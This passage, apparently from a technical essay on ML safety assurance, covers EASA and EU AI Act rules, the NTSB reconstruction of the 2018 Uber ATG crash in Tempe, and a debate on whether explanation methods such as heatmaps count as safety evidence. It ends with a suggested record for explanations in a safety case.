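All of this is still guidance or proposal. EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* aims to give applicants an early view of what the agency may expect. The newest concept paper, on which EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August, also covers advanced automation where there may be no person present. The agency proposed rules in November 2025. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet responded to comments on them, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

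The EU AI Act is binding law and has been in force since August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. Providers must ensure that high-risk systems are transparent enough for users to interpret the output, allow human oversight, and are appropriately accurate and robust. The robustness duty concerns only performance. The transparency duty comes closest to requiring explanations, but it is aimed at users rather than safety engineers and prescribes no method.

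These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The duties apply to cars and aircraft indirectly, through each sector's own laws. Article 108 of the Act amends aviation's basic safety regulation, and EASA drafted its proposed rules in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until EASA adopts those rules, aircraft manufacturers can treat them only as a preview.

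### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself under the supervision of a human operator. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software computed. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

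The software used an object's class and previous positions to predict its path. It usually assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It assigned no goal to objects in the class "other", so it treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using that object's previous positions.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
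| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other in turn | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

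The woman was walking across the road the whole time. After most changes of class, the software treated her as a new, stationary object. When it kept the class "vehicle" or "bicycle" a moment longer, it predicted that she would move along the left lane. Neither prediction placed her in the car's path. At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her on the right, but by 1.2 seconds she had walked too far for that to work.

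The software then detected an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. ATG had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the hardest braking the software allowed could not prevent the collision. In that case, the software was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gently, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. The software also limited the rate at which braking could build up to 5 m/s³. A rough calculation shows that if the car had braked immediately within that limit, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, compared with about 23 mph under the limit of 20 m/s³ that ATG adopted after the crash.

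The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she was distracted by her phone. It listed ATG's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks among the contributing factors. ATG had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for automated driving.

### The classifier and the software around it

The classifier gave the same person different classes within fractions of a second. This inconsistency is already visible in a log of the classes, so an explanation could only have added a reason for it. A counterfactual could have shown whether removing the bicycle from the sensor data changed the class to "pedestrian". If the test data had contained enough people pushing bicycles, clustering the failures might also have revealed that these cases formed a group.

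That reason might even have reassured an engineer, because "bicycle" is an understandable label for a woman pushing one, and a heatmap highlighting the wheels could have been both faithful and plausible. The label became dangerous because the software then assumed she would ride along the lane.

This assumption, the loss of her previous positions and the delayed braking all came from rules outside the classifier, so even a completely faithful explanation of the classifier would not have covered them. Engineers had designed these rules and could have found the problem by reviewing the design. They could also have tested the path prediction separately, by replacing the classifier with a dummy that switched between "vehicle" and "bicycle" while a simulated object moved steadily sideways.

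Correct classification might have saved the pedestrian. The software did not assign a goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's observed movement, as long as it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

After the crash, ATG changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its class changes, and added crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. It then replayed the crash data with newer software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, ATG reported that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is the company's own simulation, and because the newer software also included other changes, such as better classification, it does not show which change would have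 been enough.

ATG knew that pedestrians sometimes crossed away from crosswalks. Its training course for operators included dummies that simulated them, and operators told the investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. Under ISO 21448, this was a known hazardous scenario, so a safety case would have needed a claim that the car, together with its operator, could handle it. Anyone looking for evidence to support that claim would have found that the path prediction had no goal for crossing away from a crosswalk.

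ATG had no corporate safety plan at the time. US federal policy invited developers to submit a safety self-assessment, but submission was voluntary and the contents did not need the regulator's approval. In this case, writing out the safety argument would probably have exposed more problems than explaining the classifier.

### The dispute over explanations as evidence

Fahmy and colleagues argue that explanations can reveal rare unsafe conditions that an accuracy figure doesn't show. In their example, the simulator that produced the eye images samples the horizontal angle of the head uniformly between 160 and 220 degrees, so very few images show a head turned fully to one side, where one eye is barely visible. A network that got every image within one degree of either extreme wrong and all the others right would still be 96.7% accurate, but it would be wrong every time a driver turned that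 far.

Zhang and Li also want more interpretable networks for safety-critical use. They describe the decision-making part of a self-driving car as almost a black box, which people have to trust without knowing its reasons.

The example of the turned head is strong evidence against relying on a single accuracy figure, but weaker evidence for using heatmaps. Engineers who already suspect extreme head angles can report accuracy separately for each range of angles. If they don't suspect them, clustering can help, but SAFE found similar clusters without using heatmaps from the failing network. Both tools work by grouping failures, and a condition that is entirely missing from the test set produces none. Fahmy and colleagues claim only that clustering makes the analysis robust "to some extent" to imperfect test sets.

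By contrast, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network on changed inputs instead of relying on attributions. An older tradition in safety engineering supports their view. Zhang and Li report that IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, highly recommends formal methods for systems with high safety requirements, because these methods can prove that a system meets its specification. The edition they reviewed did not recommend any AI techniques.

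On this view, a safety case should rest on tests and proofs, since nobody has shown that explanations find faults reliably. The planted-fault experiments support this view, because heatmaps often failed to alert people who did not already suspect a fault. Heatmaps that show nothing suspicious are therefore weak evidence that a network has no fault.

Testing also has gaps. ATG's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Even if every trip had used the same software and none had hit a pedestrian, ATG could have concluded with 95% confidence only that such a crash would happen less than once in about 16,700 trips. That does not prove the fleet is safe when it drives the route many times a day. Formal proofs are also limited, because they cover only the changes that someone has written down.

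Explanations are most useful to a tester when the training and test data share a misleading cue, such as a hospital tag on the X-rays of one class. More tests from the same source will not reveal that the network relies on the tag. A heatmap or counterfactual may draw attention to it, and retesting the network on images without the tag then provides evidence that even someone who distrusts explanations can accept.

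### What to record with an explanation

A heatmap in a safety case is of little use to an assessor who cannot reproduce it. The table lists a suggested minimum record, with examples for the gaze classifier.

| Entry | Example | Risk if it is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network and input | Version of the weights, the image and its true gaze angle | Nobody can reproduce the explanation |
| Method and quantity explained | Integrated Gradients of the margin between "top centre" and the neighbouring class | The assessor may read an attribution of one score as an attribution of the margin |
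| Settings | Baseline, or for other methods the neighbourhood width, random seed or solver | A different setting may reverse the ranking of the features |
| Range | Brightness changes of up to 5% in the listed pixels | The assessor may assume that the result also holds in fog |
| Measured faithfulness | Share of planted faults found, and number of false alarms | A plausible picture passes for a faithful one |
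| Follow-up test | Decision after the highlighted feature was changed | A lead passes for a finding |

The settings can matter as much as the method, as LIME's neighbourhood width did in the two-feature network. For a targeted guarantee, the range must also specify the class that the proof rules out.

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) provides a vocabulary for part of this record, characterising explanation methods by properties such as scope, completeness, depth and the expertise of the audience. An assessor can use these properties to understand what kind of explanation to expect, but its faithfulness still has to be measured.

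A manufacturer can measure how reliably engineers find faults from explanations by planting faults in copies of the network and giving engineers the explanations without telling them which copies are faulty. If they find all of 29 independently planted faults, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that the procedure finds at least 90% of faults of that kind, since 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. The trial also needs sound copies, because engineers who call every network faulty would also find all 29. The result applies only to faults like the planted ones, so a trial with hospital tags gives little evidence about whether engineers would find a misplaced gaze threshold.

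To make an incident explainable, the manufacturer has to start recording before it happens. In Tempe, the car had stored its sensor data along with the classes and predicted paths, and the investigators knew which software version was running. They could therefore reconstruct the sequence of classes, and ATG could replay the crash with newer software. To explain one of those classifications, an investigator would also need the weights the network was using that evening.
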